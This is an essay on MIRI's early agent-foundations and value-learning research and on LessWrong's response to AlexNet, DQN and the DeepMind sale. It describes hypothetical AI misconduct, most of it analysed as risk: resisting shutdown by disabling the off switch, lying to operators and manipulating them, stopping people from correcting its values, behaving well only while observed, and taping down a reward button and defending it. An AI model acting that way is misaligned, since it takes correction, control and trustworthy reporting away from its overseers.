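Corrigibility means that an AI accepts correction. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value from finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down, and there is a 30% chance that someone will. Leaving the off switch alone is worth 7, and disabling it is worth 10. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed making the AI indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its goals so that a shutdown also counts as 10. The AI then gains nothing by disabling the switch or by keeping it working. Soares and Fallenstein called the proposal a partial solution.

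The last topic is value learning, the approach to giving an AI its goals that Bostrom had also found promising.

The agenda discusses all six topics without mentioning neural networks, AlexNet or DQN. The table lists the kind of reasoner the agenda discusses under each topic. The last row also covers the supporting paper on value learning.

| Topic | Kind of reasoner discussed | Neural networks or deep learning |
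|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Solomonoff's ideal predictor and AIXI | Not mentioned |
| Decision theory | Programs that may be copies of each other or know each other's code | Not mentioned |
| Logical uncertainty | A reasoner that gives probabilities to sentences of logic | Not mentioned |
| Self-trust | An agent that tries to verify its successor's reasoning | Not mentioned |
| Corrigibility | An agent that maximises a utility function | Not mentioned |
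| Value learning | A program that learns from labelled examples | Not named, but learning to recognise cats is the main comparison |

Two passages come close to discussing neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein warned that people might build smarter-than-human systems from heuristics that "work for reasons we don't quite understand", and thought it unlikely that anyone could align such systems. That description fits neural networks well, so the agenda did not rule them out as a route to superintelligence. According to the other passage, an intelligent agent would have reasons to improve its own vision and language, so human researchers concerned with safety didn't need to work on those. Computer vision, the field AlexNet had transformed, was thus a low priority for MIRI.

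MIRI deliberately did not specify which technology advanced AI would use. On its web page for the agenda, MIRI explains that little is known about how smarter-than-human systems will work, so the research concentrates on basic concepts and theory. In a later version, retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they were studying problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

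This claim is stronger for some topics than for others. Any AI that acts in the world is part of that world, and any AI with goals may have a reason to avoid being switched off. But the difficulty with Gödel's theorem arises only if an AI checks its successor by formal proof or something similar. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles appear in early probabilistic logics, but DQN doesn't use anything like those either. Even where a neural network faces the same problem as an ideal agent, the same solution may not work. A proof that an ideal agent would accept shutdown gives little reason to expect the same of a trained network unless someone can show that the network approximates that agent.

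### Learning values from labelled cases

Value learning is the topic closest to what neural networks were already doing. Soares (2015) devoted a paper to it, *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI announced on its blog in *New report* on 29 January 2015.

Soares began by explaining why simple goals go wrong. In an old proposal by Hibbard, which Yudkowsky had also criticised, an AI would try to produce as many signs of human happiness as possible. Soares pointed out that this goal depends on the number of happy-looking, human-shaped things, but not on their size or whether they matter morally. An AI with 1,000 tonnes of material could make about 14,000 smiling figures of 70 kilograms each, or 143 million of 7 grams. Since only the number counts, it would choose the tiny ones. He compared this with a theorem of linear programming, under which the best solution lies at a corner of the space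 of possibilities. Adding prohibitions doesn't help much. If programmers forbid mechanical figures, the AI may drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

Soares thought it difficult if not impossible to write a rule for recognising a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it. Perhaps they could train an AI to recognise good outcomes in the same way. He imagined an AI that builds a model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and picks the outcome with the highest rating. People would label some outcomes as good or bad, and the AI would use these labels to adjust its ratings.

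Suppose the training data contain thousands of happy people, labelled 1, and thousands of suffering people, labelled 0. Each case has three features:

| Case | Looks happy | Human | Plastic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suffering person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling doll (not in the training data) | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

The rules "whatever looks happy is good", "whatever looks happy and is human is good", and "whatever looks happy and is not plastic is good" all fit every labelled case. Only the first rule counts the doll as good, but the data contain no dolls. A million more examples of people would not show which rule is right, because all of them would be human and none plastic. If the AI settles on the first rule, it has a reason to fill the world with smiling dolls.

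Testing the AI on cases held back from training doesn't reveal the mistake either, as Soares illustrated with the tank story. Yudkowsky had told the story about a neural network, but Soares calls the detector just "an algorithm".

If 20 features are the same in all the happy cases, a rule could require any combination of them, so 2^20, or about a million, rules fit the data equally well. An AI could narrow these down by asking people about cases that the data leave open. In this simple example, 20 questions would be enough. For each feature, the AI would describe a happy case that lacks it and ask whether the case is still good.

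Real situations have far more than 20 features. Soares imagined an AI that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest. At one question a minute, day and night, a week would cover about 10,000 features. People can skip most of these questions because they already know that brains matter more than wind patterns. Soares called finding the important gaps "ambiguity identification" and regarded it as an open problem.

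An AI with a good model of its operators could work out which questions matter to them. Soares discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour, but thought the existing versions inadequate because they define those goals in terms of what the person observes. In his example, an operator asks an AI to hide a friend who is in danger. The AI could abandon the friend, spend the money saved on improving the operator's life and report that the friend is safe. If the operator believes the report, what they observe is better than if the AI had hidden the friend. An AI might also manipulate its operators into wanting things that are easier to provide.

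Another difficulty arises if the AI is already acting while it learns. An AI that gives dolls a high rating may predict that more labels will lower that rating. It would count this as a loss by its current ratings, so it has a reason to stop people from labelling anything else. Value learning therefore depends on corrigibility, for which nobody had a complete proposal.

### If the learner is a neural network

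The ambiguity comes from the data, so using a neural network as the learner doesn't remove it, though it does affect how the learner resolves it. Suppose the learner is a single unit with one input for each feature in the table, trained by the standard error-correcting rule. After enough training, the weight for "looks happy" is 1 and the weight for "human" is 0, because suffering people are human too and their label is 0. The input for "plastic" is 0 in every training case, so its weight stays at its random starting value whatever the labels are. If that value is 0.1, the doll scores 1.1, more than a happy person, but at −0.1 it scores only 0.9.

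A network with hidden units could learn one of the other rules instead. Which one it learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure as well as the data. Soares expected trouble because the "simplest generalization" from such data may be the wrong one. In 2015, nobody could reliably predict which generalisation that would be for a large neural network.

Neural networks also make it harder to find the ambiguities. A program that stores its rules explicitly can list the rules that still fit the training data and search for a case on which they disagree. Training a network produces one set of weights and no list of alternatives. Programmers could train several networks from different starting weights and ask people about the cases on which the networks disagree. In the example, this would draw attention to plastic, since one unit gives the doll 1.1 and the other 0.9,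 but not to "human", which both units have learned to ignore. Agreement between networks is therefore only weak evidence that they have learned the right thing.

Neural networks are good at learning concepts that nobody can define. AlexNet had learned to distinguish a thousand categories, and a much larger network trained on examples of dolls, robots and actors as well as people might learn something close to the human idea of happiness. This would improve on the simple recogniser in Hibbard's proposal, but it would solve only part of the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which addressed the problem for systems trained by machine learning, requires an agent both to understand its user's intentions and to achieve them robustly. Soares had already drawn the same distinction. People know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway, and an AI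 could likewise understand what its programmers intended without being motivated to do it.

### The argument of *MIRI's Approach*

Soares (2015) finally discussed neural networks by name in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay for MIRI's fundraiser that summer. He defended the claim that researchers can find useful problems by asking what they could not solve even if the task were much simpler. He argued that solving these problems would help people build safer AI systems "regardless of their architecture".

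Soares started from the premise that it is dangerous to build a powerful AI without understanding why it works. His example was deep neural networks, which researchers were making more capable without a theory of why they worked so well or "a solid idea of what goes on beneath the hood". MIRI had made similar complaints before, but usually about neural networks alongside other opaque methods. Soares acknowledged that many researchers were working on theory and on tools for inspecting networks, and that trial and error had produced many useful applications. But he thought trial and error would be too risky with a superintelligence, which might find solutions as unexpected as Bird and Layzell's radio.

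Soares also imagined neural network researchers who had never heard of probability theory. They could probably have got quite far, but they would have had trouble working out when their programs would fail. For example, if a program gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes's rule multiplies that zero by another number. Soares suspected that parts of AI theory as large as probability theory were still missing.

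The next premise is that nobody could build a beneficial AI even with unlimited computing power. Soares contrasted this with computer vision, which he thought unlimited computing power would make solvable. He imagined an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A computer the size of Jupiter could treat every possible program, up to some length, as a theory of how the box works, discard those that made wrong predictions and give the answer that the remaining programs predict will score highest. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the computer might break it open and set the score to the maximum.

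No such method exists for an AI that must make as much diamond as possible. No box scores its actions, so the AI must look inside its own model of the world and count the diamonds it expects. The programs in the vision example are black boxes that only predict scores, and nobody knows how to find a carbon atom in one. In a footnote, Soares described deep learning as "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people could already solve by brute force. He considered such problems important for making AI more capable but less important for making it safe.

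Soares then argued that solving a problem in principle makes it easier to solve in practice. Shannon's paper came 46 years before Deep Blue, but it supplied the concepts that Deep Blue used. He added that DeepMind's founders had named four signs that it was time to start working on AGI, and that one was the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which gave a theoretical account of reinforcement learning.

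Soares's last premise was that researchers have often laid such foundations well before anyone needed them. He cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess. MIRI had only three researchers at the time, but Soares believed the method produced more than enough problems for a larger team.

### Why study idealised agents first?

The first premise is plausible, but it supports any research that helps people understand powerful AI, including research on the neural networks that they don't understand. To justify studying idealised agents instead, Soares needed the other three premises and the fact that MIRI chose problems that few people were working on. Leaving neural networks to others was sensible for an organisation with three researchers, though it would have been a poor plan for the whole field.

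The historical premise is the weakest because Soares listed only successes. The agenda acknowledges that application has often come before theory. Krizhevsky and colleagues, for example, trained the neural network AlexNet without a theory that explained why such a large network would do well on new pictures. They also did not need a brute-force solution to computer vision, although AIXI had in effect provided one on paper.

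DQN is a better test of the claim that a solution in principle helps, because such a solution existed long before DeepMind built DQN. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the formula that DeepMind later used to calculate DQN's training targets. Bellman's theory was developed for an ideal case, so DeepMind's reliance on it supports Soares.

The theory specified what problem DQN was meant to solve, which is the first kind of understanding in the agenda, but it didn't explain why this network, with these weights, would give good estimates on screens it had never seen, or what its hidden units had learned to detect. Those questions require the second kind, an account of why a particular system solves its problem, which Soares and Fallenstein had postponed until somebody had a practical design for smarter-than-human AI. Most of the dangers *MIRI's Approach* describes in deep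 neural networks also concern this second kind of understanding.

Soares could have replied that researchers lacked even the first kind for the goals he cared about. Nobody had a formula like Bellman's for the goal of making diamonds, let alone for human values. This is a good reason for some people to work on the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory has to come first, because researchers could have studied what networks learn at the same time.

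### Objections and replies

Critics raised this point as soon as MIRI released the agenda. In the LessWrong thread *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader argued that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would help, but none existed, and he thought it imprudent to wait for one. Another reader objected to the chess analogy, arguing that basic physics was not enough for bridge building and aviation because materials and air behaved in ways too complicated to predict without experiments. Soares accepted that practical work was necessary, but he did not think current systems were close enough to AGI for experiments on them to be useful later.

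The commenter Mark_Friedenbach questioned whether there was an ideal to find, arguing that human intelligence is a changing collection of learned heuristics that doesn't approximate any underlying formula. People are generally intelligent without a rigorous theory of counterfactuals or explicit probabilities for logical statements. Mark_Friedenbach recommended working with existing AGI projects such as CogPrime, a design that combines many specialised programs.

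Soares granted that people could probably reach general intelligence by adding heuristics, but he expected shortcuts, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings. He also thought that a system produced by something like evolution would be very hard to align. He wrote that the solution would take more than a bigger database of common sense, a bigger version of CogPrime's memory or "deeper neural networks". This is his clearest statement at the time about neural networks as a route to AGI. He did not expect greater depth alone to be enough, though he didn't rule out neural networks playing a part.

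In a 2015 LessWrong discussion of MIRI's new online research forum, a commenter complained that an approach that puts theory first and ignores practicalities "is useless until it nears completion". The commenter expected AGI within 10 to 15 years and asked whether MIRI would have practical results by then. They argued that theory and practice advance together in most of engineering, and suggested that MIRI could start with something like an advertising system that doesn't show whisky adverts to alcoholics, because the results would help people now and might also apply to the larger problem.

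A researcher who worked for MIRI replied that designing a safe AI is easier with unlimited computing power than with limited power, so it makes sense to try that first. The researcher added that Turing had developed the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer about a century earlier. Someone else observed that progress in neural networks had followed faster computers, which let researchers try new things, and that good algorithms had rarely existed before the hardware needed to run them.

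The MIRI researcher thought AGI was fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The researcher thought it might be worth having half-finished solutions by then just in case, but admitted to not knowing a good way to make them. This left the critic's main point largely unanswered. That point mattered less if AGI was many decades away, and another commenter's median estimate was about 2070.

The same researcher also explained how neural networks might fit into MIRI's work. Researchers could first design a safe AI around Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and then ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to take its place. An article on whether deep learning can learn human values would be welcome on the forum, but one about its results on standard tasks would not. However, this substitution could make the design less safe if the network made mistakes in situations unlike its training data, which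 were the situations that worried MIRI most.

In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, the LessWrong user jacob_cannell criticized the essay from a deep learning standpoint. According to jacob_cannell, good researchers do need to know at least roughly what goes on inside their networks, and they already had some theory, since training can be seen as approximate Bayesian inference. The comment compared machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge new techniques by experiment. Researchers could likewise test the safety of a population of 100 childlike AGIs, keep the safest designs and repeat the process as the systems became more intelligent. But, as Soares had stressed in the value learning paper, an AI that knows people are watching may behave well only until the tests are over.

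Another commenter argued that assuming unlimited computing power directs attention to the wrong problems. AIXI can use a single model of the world at the finest level of detail, so it is unclear how it would find diamonds in that model. A real AI would switch between coarse and detailed models as needed, and could not work without connecting them. Ordinary machine learning research might therefore solve that problem as a by-product.

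Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems could have said that the world was too messy for anything but special-purpose rules. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, such as Bayesian networks, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Soares expected more such discoveries. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world, and strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain. He wondered whether jacob_cannell instead expected the answer "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

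In reply, jacob_cannell wrote that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere. jacob_cannell listed Go among the remaining exceptions, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within a year. This showed that neural networks were spreading faster than improved theory could explain, but it did not settle whether anyone could safely build an AGI that way.

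MIRI announced in its *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) that it was assigning half its team to "advanced neural-network-inspired systems". Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems, including the problem of ambiguous training data.

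## How LessWrong received AlexNet, DQN and the sale of DeepMind

LessWrong readers could comment on a new result within hours, so the forum is a good place to see what people interested in AI risk thought of neural networks at the time. There were four obvious occasions for discussion: the ImageNet result and its press coverage in late 2012, the Atari preprint of December 2013, Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 and the *Nature* paper of February 2015. Searches turn up a long discussion of only the purchase. *Google may be trying to take over the world* (2014) has 133 comments, most of them about whether AI is dangerous and whether MIRI deserves a hearing, with little about DeepMind's technical work.

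GreaterWrong (2014), a site that mirrors LessWrong, dates the thread to 27 January 2014. The table compares the thread with other AI posts from around the time of the first three events. Points are upvotes minus downvotes.

| Date | LessWrong post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2012 | "How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to" | 19 | 18 |
| 20 November 2012 | The Evil AI Overlord List | 44 | 80 |
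| 21 November 2012 | IBM simulate a "brain" with 500 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses | 7 | 23 |
| 10 December 2012 | The challenges of bringing up AIs | 16 | 27 |
| 22 December 2012 | UFAI cannot be the Great Filter | 61 | 93 |
| 1 January 2014 | What if Strong AI is just not possible? | 11 | 101 |
| 27 January 2014 | Google may be trying to take over the world | 33 | 133 |

### The ImageNet result and the press

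On 23 November 2012, six weeks after ImageNet released its results, the *New York Times* published *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff 2012). The article described software that a student team led by Hinton had designed for a drug development contest. Markoff expected better pattern recognition to help marketers search records of consumer behaviour and to make surveillance cheaper. He also quoted LeCun, who called the recent jump in accuracy "very rare indeed". A post about the article on the technology site Slashdot, *A.I. Advances Through Deep Learning*, drew 162 comments.

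GreaterWrong (2012) lists 50 LessWrong posts from 16 to 23 November, at least eight of them about AI, and no title mentions ImageNet, Hinton or deep learning. The list ends on the day the *Times* article appeared, so it can't show how readers reacted to it. It does suggest that the ImageNet result, by then more than a month old, was not a major topic.

The closest item on the list to neural network news is the link about IBM's simulated "brain". Bostrom similarly cited a brain simulation from the same month and left out AlexNet. People who regarded whole brain emulation as a serious route to AGI would have found a simulation with more neurons than a human brain more relevant than a program that labelled photographs.

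Krizhevsky and colleagues presented the AlexNet paper in early December. Two LessWrong posts from that month dealt with questions that do not depend on which kind of program is ahead in a contest. Stuart Armstrong's, which appears in GreaterWrong's list for those days, was on the challenges of bringing up AIs. The other, one of the month's most popular, argued that unfriendly AI could not be the Great Filter, the hypothetical obstacle that would explain why people see no alien civilisations.

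Some readers did follow industry news. In *Open Thread, December 16-31, 2012*, the user A1987dM asked how news about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, probably that Google had just hired him, affected the chance that the first superhuman AI would be Friendly. A1987dM guessed that the news raised that chance, and treated the effect on safety as depending on the views of the person in charge. Readers approached the DeepMind sale in much the same way a year later.

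Web searches for LessWrong together with "deep learning", "Hinton" and "New York Times" find no post on the *Times* article, but this is weak evidence that nobody discussed it. Users often put short links and news in open threads, and a search engine may not separately index the 215 comments in the open thread for the second half of November. Users also delete posts and accounts, as the user who started the DeepMind thread did. The searches did not include "ImageNet" or "AlexNet", though "AlexNet" would have helped little because the network got that nickname later.

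That month, the institute that became MIRI discussed forecasts in more general terms. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* described a study of past predictions about human-level AI, concluded that people should widen their confidence intervals, and added that "we can't confidently state that AI is far off". This is sensible advice about expert predictions, though someone with a very wide range of dates has more reason than most to look for evidence that would narrow it. The newsletter also included replies by the institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, to critics of brain emulation and of fast AI progress.

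### One student's recollection

At least one person, David Krueger, did connect AlexNet with AGI in late 2012, by his own later account. Krueger, now an AI researcher, was giving up on a career in music and had signed up for about a dozen online courses. He settled on Hinton's course on neural networks without knowing who Hinton was. In 2009, while doing neuroscience research in Houston, he had heard a professor give a five-minute talk on deep learning that ended with the conventional view that it didn't work.

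The course led Krueger to think that AGI might take only a couple of decades. He had previously thought it was at least a century away. AlexNet impressed him, and so did a network that generated text one character at a time, because its rambling output contained plausible new words. He already feared that competition would push people into replacing themselves with AI, so he decided to join a deep learning group.

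When Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to it, or had not thought about it. He found that they mostly had not thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said it would eat the earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

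The group began discussing AI risk in earnest after *Superintelligence* appeared. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the interview to the group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

Krueger wrote this account more than a decade later, when deep learning had taken over the field. People remember their successful forecasts better than their failures, and someone who took the same course and thought no more about it would have little reason to write about it. Krueger reproduces his email from the mailing list discussion, which documents his worry about extinction at that time, but the only evidence that he changed his forecast in 2012 is his own memory. If he remembers correctly, a beginner could reach that forecast from free lectures,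 without any contacts in the field.

### The Atari preprint

A search for LessWrong, DeepMind and Atari in December 2013 finds no post about the preprint by Mnih and colleagues, but the search did not include the name "DQN". Atari could also be mentioned in any of three threads from New Year's Day 2014: a user's question about what would follow if "strong AI" were impossible (101 comments, according to GreaterWrong), a thread for predictions about 2014 (62 comments) and an open thread (145 comments).

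If LessWrong missed the DQN preprint, it was not alone. Thirteen months after the preprint appeared, Mind Hacks' *Pwned by a self learning AI* (2015) still called it "barely mentioned" and thought it "may herald a quiet revolution in artificial intelligence". Mind Hacks had found the paper through a link in a magazine profile of Hassabis. DeepMind was no longer obscure by then, because Google had bought it a month after the preprint.

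### Google buys DeepMind

Google confirmed the purchase on Sunday 26 January 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* covered it as business news and counted it as Google's ninth robotics-oriented purchase in little over a year, although DeepMind made no robots. The article quoted the company's website, which said DeepMind combined machine learning and neuroscience to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms".

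The LessWrong thread began with a similar list of purchases, including the robot maker Boston Dynamics, but its author soon asked whether anyone had had "a polite word with them about not killing all humans". Several readers found it reassuring that Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, knew about AI risk and that Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's biggest donors, had ties to the company. Another thought that hiring AGI researchers and putting them to work on self-driving cars would be a good way to delay a dangerous AI.

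Others worried about Google as a company. One thought an overly powerful corporation was a far bigger risk than a rogue AI, and asked whether antitrust law should have stopped Google long before. Kurzweil's role there troubled a few people because he had argued that AGI would be no threat once humans merged with machines. They complained that he never explained how he knew this would happen.

DeepMind's research came up mainly in one comment, a reply to a reader who recalled that Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had doubted in October 2012 whether Google even had an AGI team. The commenter, probably Muehlhauser himself, said he still didn't know of one. He described DeepMind as having long-term AGI ambitions and working on "game AI as an intermediate step". He thought this work was probably more relevant to AGI than OpenCog, the open-source project associated with Goertzel's CogPrime design.

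That is the closest the thread comes to a verdict on DQN. It is favourable, but it only compares DQN with one small project and doesn't address how soon AGI might arrive. Hardly anyone else discussed dates. One participant thought that many advances were still needed before an AI could hold a conversation. Another, without giving figures, attributed to Google the belief that AGI would need so much computation and training data that, for a long time, people could physically overpower a dangerous system.

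### Should Google listen to MIRI?

A reader who was unconvinced by MIRI proposed that Google's brightest researchers spend two weeks talking to MIRI full-time and then each write a report on whether to take its position seriously. MIRI would comment on the drafts. The reader hoped this would settle the matter for outsiders.

The user private_messaging compared the idea to making physicists at CERN spend two weeks with a self-taught critic who thinks their collider will create a black hole. private_messaging argued that if a risk is real, the most accomplished people in the field are the most likely to notice it. The same side also held that outsiders should first do something notable, such as write an AI that "plays some game really well", and that Legg's company had evidently done so. By this reasoning, DeepMind's success was a reason to trust its founders' judgement, which would include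 Legg's concern about AI risk.

A critic of MIRI offered a longer comparison with nuclear power. In it, several teams are designing the first reactors, and one warns that any reactor will explode like a bomb unless it has a very fast control system. Every design except that team's has a negative temperature coefficient, meaning that the reaction slows down as the fuel gets hotter. The critic argued that MIRI similarly feared a self-improving AI with a fixed goal because it planned to build one.

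The comparison assumes that other AI designs have a built-in brake. Engineers can calculate and measure a reactor's temperature coefficient, but no participant identified an equivalent property in learning systems such as DQN. The critic would have needed one to show that the warning applied only to MIRI's design.

Another sceptic argued that an AI stupid enough to confuse human happiness with smiley faces would make equally bad mistakes about nanotechnology or weapons, so it could not take over the world. The sceptic added that its makers would notice and rebuild it. The argument works if an AI learns its goals and its facts in the same way and gets equal feedback on both. However, an AI may get its facts right and its goals wrong. If it is wrong about how a machine works, it finds out when the machine fails, but if it has the wrong goal, it can achieve that goal perfectly and never see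 evidence of a mistake.

One defender of MIRI's concerns tried to show that even a trivial goal could be dangerous. In the commenter's example, an AI that must compute 1 + 1 gets 2 and assigns a probability of 0.99999999999999983 to having finished. Because it has no other goal, it copies itself and seizes resources so that it can keep checking the answer. The commenter conceded that programmers could easily prevent this by counting the task as done above some level of confidence, but argued that other goals might have similar consequences that nobody had foreseen.

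The sceptic called this the most convincing reply so far and asked how Norvig or Hinton would respond to it. The defender declined to guess, saying they knew Norvig's work only from his textbook, an online course and a few articles, and Hinton's even less well. Hinton was the best-known researcher in deep learning, yet fifteen months after AlexNet, one of the more careful participants in LessWrong's main thread about a deep learning company knew little of his work.

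### Neural networks and reward

Two comments in the thread dismissed the idea that neural networks would suddenly become dangerous. One writer thought that a self-improving AI would need to represent its beliefs in a form it could carry over to a new design, and that this was "why nobody really worries too much about neural networks". The weights of one network are generally useless in a network with a different structure, but that would not stop an AI from training a successor from scratch.

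The other comment called neural networks particularly unlikely to undergo a "hard take-off", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability. The writer expected gradual progress and compared an early AI to their dog, which whined for food but couldn't get into the cupboard where it was kept. People would therefore have a lot of practice with weak systems before anyone built a strong one. That practice would help, provided that weak systems failed in the same ways as strong ones, but the dog's behavior doesn't show what it would do if it could open the cupboard.

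The longest technical exchange concerned reinforcement learning, which DQN combined with a neural network. Participants imagined an AI that people reward by pressing a button. One expected a clever AI to get the button taped down and then stop anyone from removing the tape. Another replied that an even cleverer AI would change its own memory and internal clock, so that it registered an endless reward at once and had nothing left to protect. The first was persuaded and concluded that rogue reinforcement learners were "dead easy to kill".

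Whether they would be depends on what the AI has changed. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, as in the earlier example of wireheading. If the AI has rewired itself so that every action brings this reward, every action is worth 100 and the AI has no basis for choosing between them. Another commenter made the same point without numbers, saying that the AI can no longer plan once everything brings the same reward.

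If the AI instead tapes the button, and there is a 5% chance at each step that somebody removes the tape for good and ends the reward, the tape is worth only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16.8. The AI has a strong reason to keep people away from the tape, because that would raise the tape's value to 100. Nobody in the thread gave a good reason to expect an AI to rewire itself completely before it could defend the tape.

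One commenter questioned whether training with rewards produces an AI that wants rewards. Evolution "rewarded" reproduction, yet people invented birth control. A network trained by reward might likewise pursue whatever goals the training had given it and have no interest in the button. The reply was that artificial neural networks work as reinforcement learners "by construction and mathematical proof", which is wrong in general, since AlexNet learned from labelled photographs and received no rewards.

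DQN is a harder case because its designers built it to choose the action with the highest estimated score. But those estimates come from past training, so if someone stopped the training and then changed how the game awards points, the network would still choose actions based on the old scoring. The commenter's distinction between the reward and what the network has learned therefore applies even to DQN. This was one of the few points in the thread that would have changed how a reader thought about DeepMind's system.

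### The ethics board

Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. According to a report in the thread, DeepMind had insisted on it, and according to the comment probably written by Muehlhauser, the company had been considering such a board before the sale. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had also talked to DeepMind about safety standards. *Google may be trying to take over the world* quotes an anonymous machine learning researcher who told the news site Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that it was far too early for such concerns.

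Many of the forum's readers also expected the board to deal with ordinary problems, such as privacy, the safety of cars and robots, and search results favouring drug companies that pay for advertising. One reader imagined a search engine that directs traffic and has to decide whether to send drivers down a congested road so that an ambulance can pass. These guesses were reasonable for a company that made most of its money from search, and none of the problems required AGI.

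Press coverage was more dramatic. On 29 January, Bosker's (2014) *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* reported that experts wanted the board to consider the moral implications of Google's AI projects and write rules for how its systems should behave. A shorter LessWrong thread, *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, linked to the article. The poster was pleased that such a prominent publication had linked to LessWrong, and thought that Legg, Tallinn and others had used the sale to bring Friendly AI to the attention of Google's leaders.

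The links led to a question-and-answer session that Legg had given LessWrong in 2011. A user asked Legg for a follow-up, but he replied that DeepMind was not talking to the media. The unanswered questions included whether his opinion about the risks had changed, how far people at DeepMind and Google agreed with MIRI, and whether he believed Google would create an AGI. Another reader asked whether DeepMind could take back its intellectual property if Google ignored the board. Somebody answered that Google's lawyers made this a poor way to enforce anything, but that the board might get the company's founders involved. A third person expected it to matter only if DeepMind joined Google X, the research division where Sergey Brin spent his time. By then, someone had reported in the main thread that DeepMind would work with the search team.

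Legg had disagreed with MIRI about strategy well before the sale. A LessWrong post titled *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* links to an essay he wrote before founding DeepMind, in which he argued that MIRI was betting everything on one carefully controlled project to build a provably correct AI. He thought that project was almost certain to fail, and preferred an organisation that would invest in several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. The person who posted the link gave him a lot of credit for achieving so many of his ambitions. DeepMind had attracted Google's money but had not yet shown that it could make AGI safe, which was the purpose of Legg's plan.

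### The *Nature* paper

DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran and Hassabis announced the *Nature* paper on Google Research's blog on 25 February 2015. The paper received much more publicity than the preprint. The searches described above did not cover LessWrong's response to the paper or MIRI's blog in the weeks after the DeepMind sale, so they don't show that LessWrong ignored the paper or that MIRI ignored the sale.

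The *Guardian* had reported that some people hailed DeepMind's video game program as a first step towards "true AI". People kept asking Goertzel about the program, so he responded on his blog with *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI*. He called it "certainly cool" and an advance on the earlier Atari demonstration, but considered it "good solid work in deep reinforcement learning" and not a breakthrough. This was a fair judgement of the method, most of which was already in the 2013 preprint. The new evidence was the wider range of games, which left much less reason to attribute the first results to a lucky choice of games.

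## Forum authors who built their arguments on neural networks

Most LessWrong readers had little to say about neural networks, but by 2015 a few authors were building their arguments on them. Jacob Cannell and Kaj Sotala wrote on the forum. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, wrote mainly on his own blog, and argued with Cannell in the comments on one of Sotala's posts. Cannell expected AGI to be a large learning system. Sotala asked whether such a system would form the same concepts as people do, and Christiano asked how people could direct it.

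### The brain as a universal learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Cannell argued that people learn almost all their mental abilities, and that genes supply only a learning mechanism, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. He contrasted this with the nearly opposite view of evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved for tasks like recognising faces and choosing mates. Cannell thought that LessWrong's founding essays relied heavily on their view.

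He called anything built this way a universal learning machine. It starts with a prior (an initial preference among the programs it might learn), a utility function that defines success, and a learning algorithm. It uses the algorithm to improve both its own program and its effect on the world.

Cannell's main evidence came from brains that had received unusual input. In a study published in 2000, researchers redirected ferrets' visual pathways to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as normal. A 2011 brain-imaging study found that blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes processed those echoes mostly in regions that sighted people use for vision.

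A reader objected that in all these cases one sense had replaced another, and asked whether anyone had seen part of the cortex take on a drastically different function, such as motor cortex processing sensory input. Cannell couldn't name a case. The experiments are therefore better evidence for general-purpose learning within the senses than across the whole brain.

Cannell also argued from the size of the genome. By his figures, the brain has about 100 trillion connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so even if every letter described the brain, there would be more than 16,000 connections for each bit. Genes therefore can't specify each connection separately, but Cannell stressed that they can specify a pattern that repeats many times. Even so, a short genetic instruction could have a large effect on what a person notices or wants.

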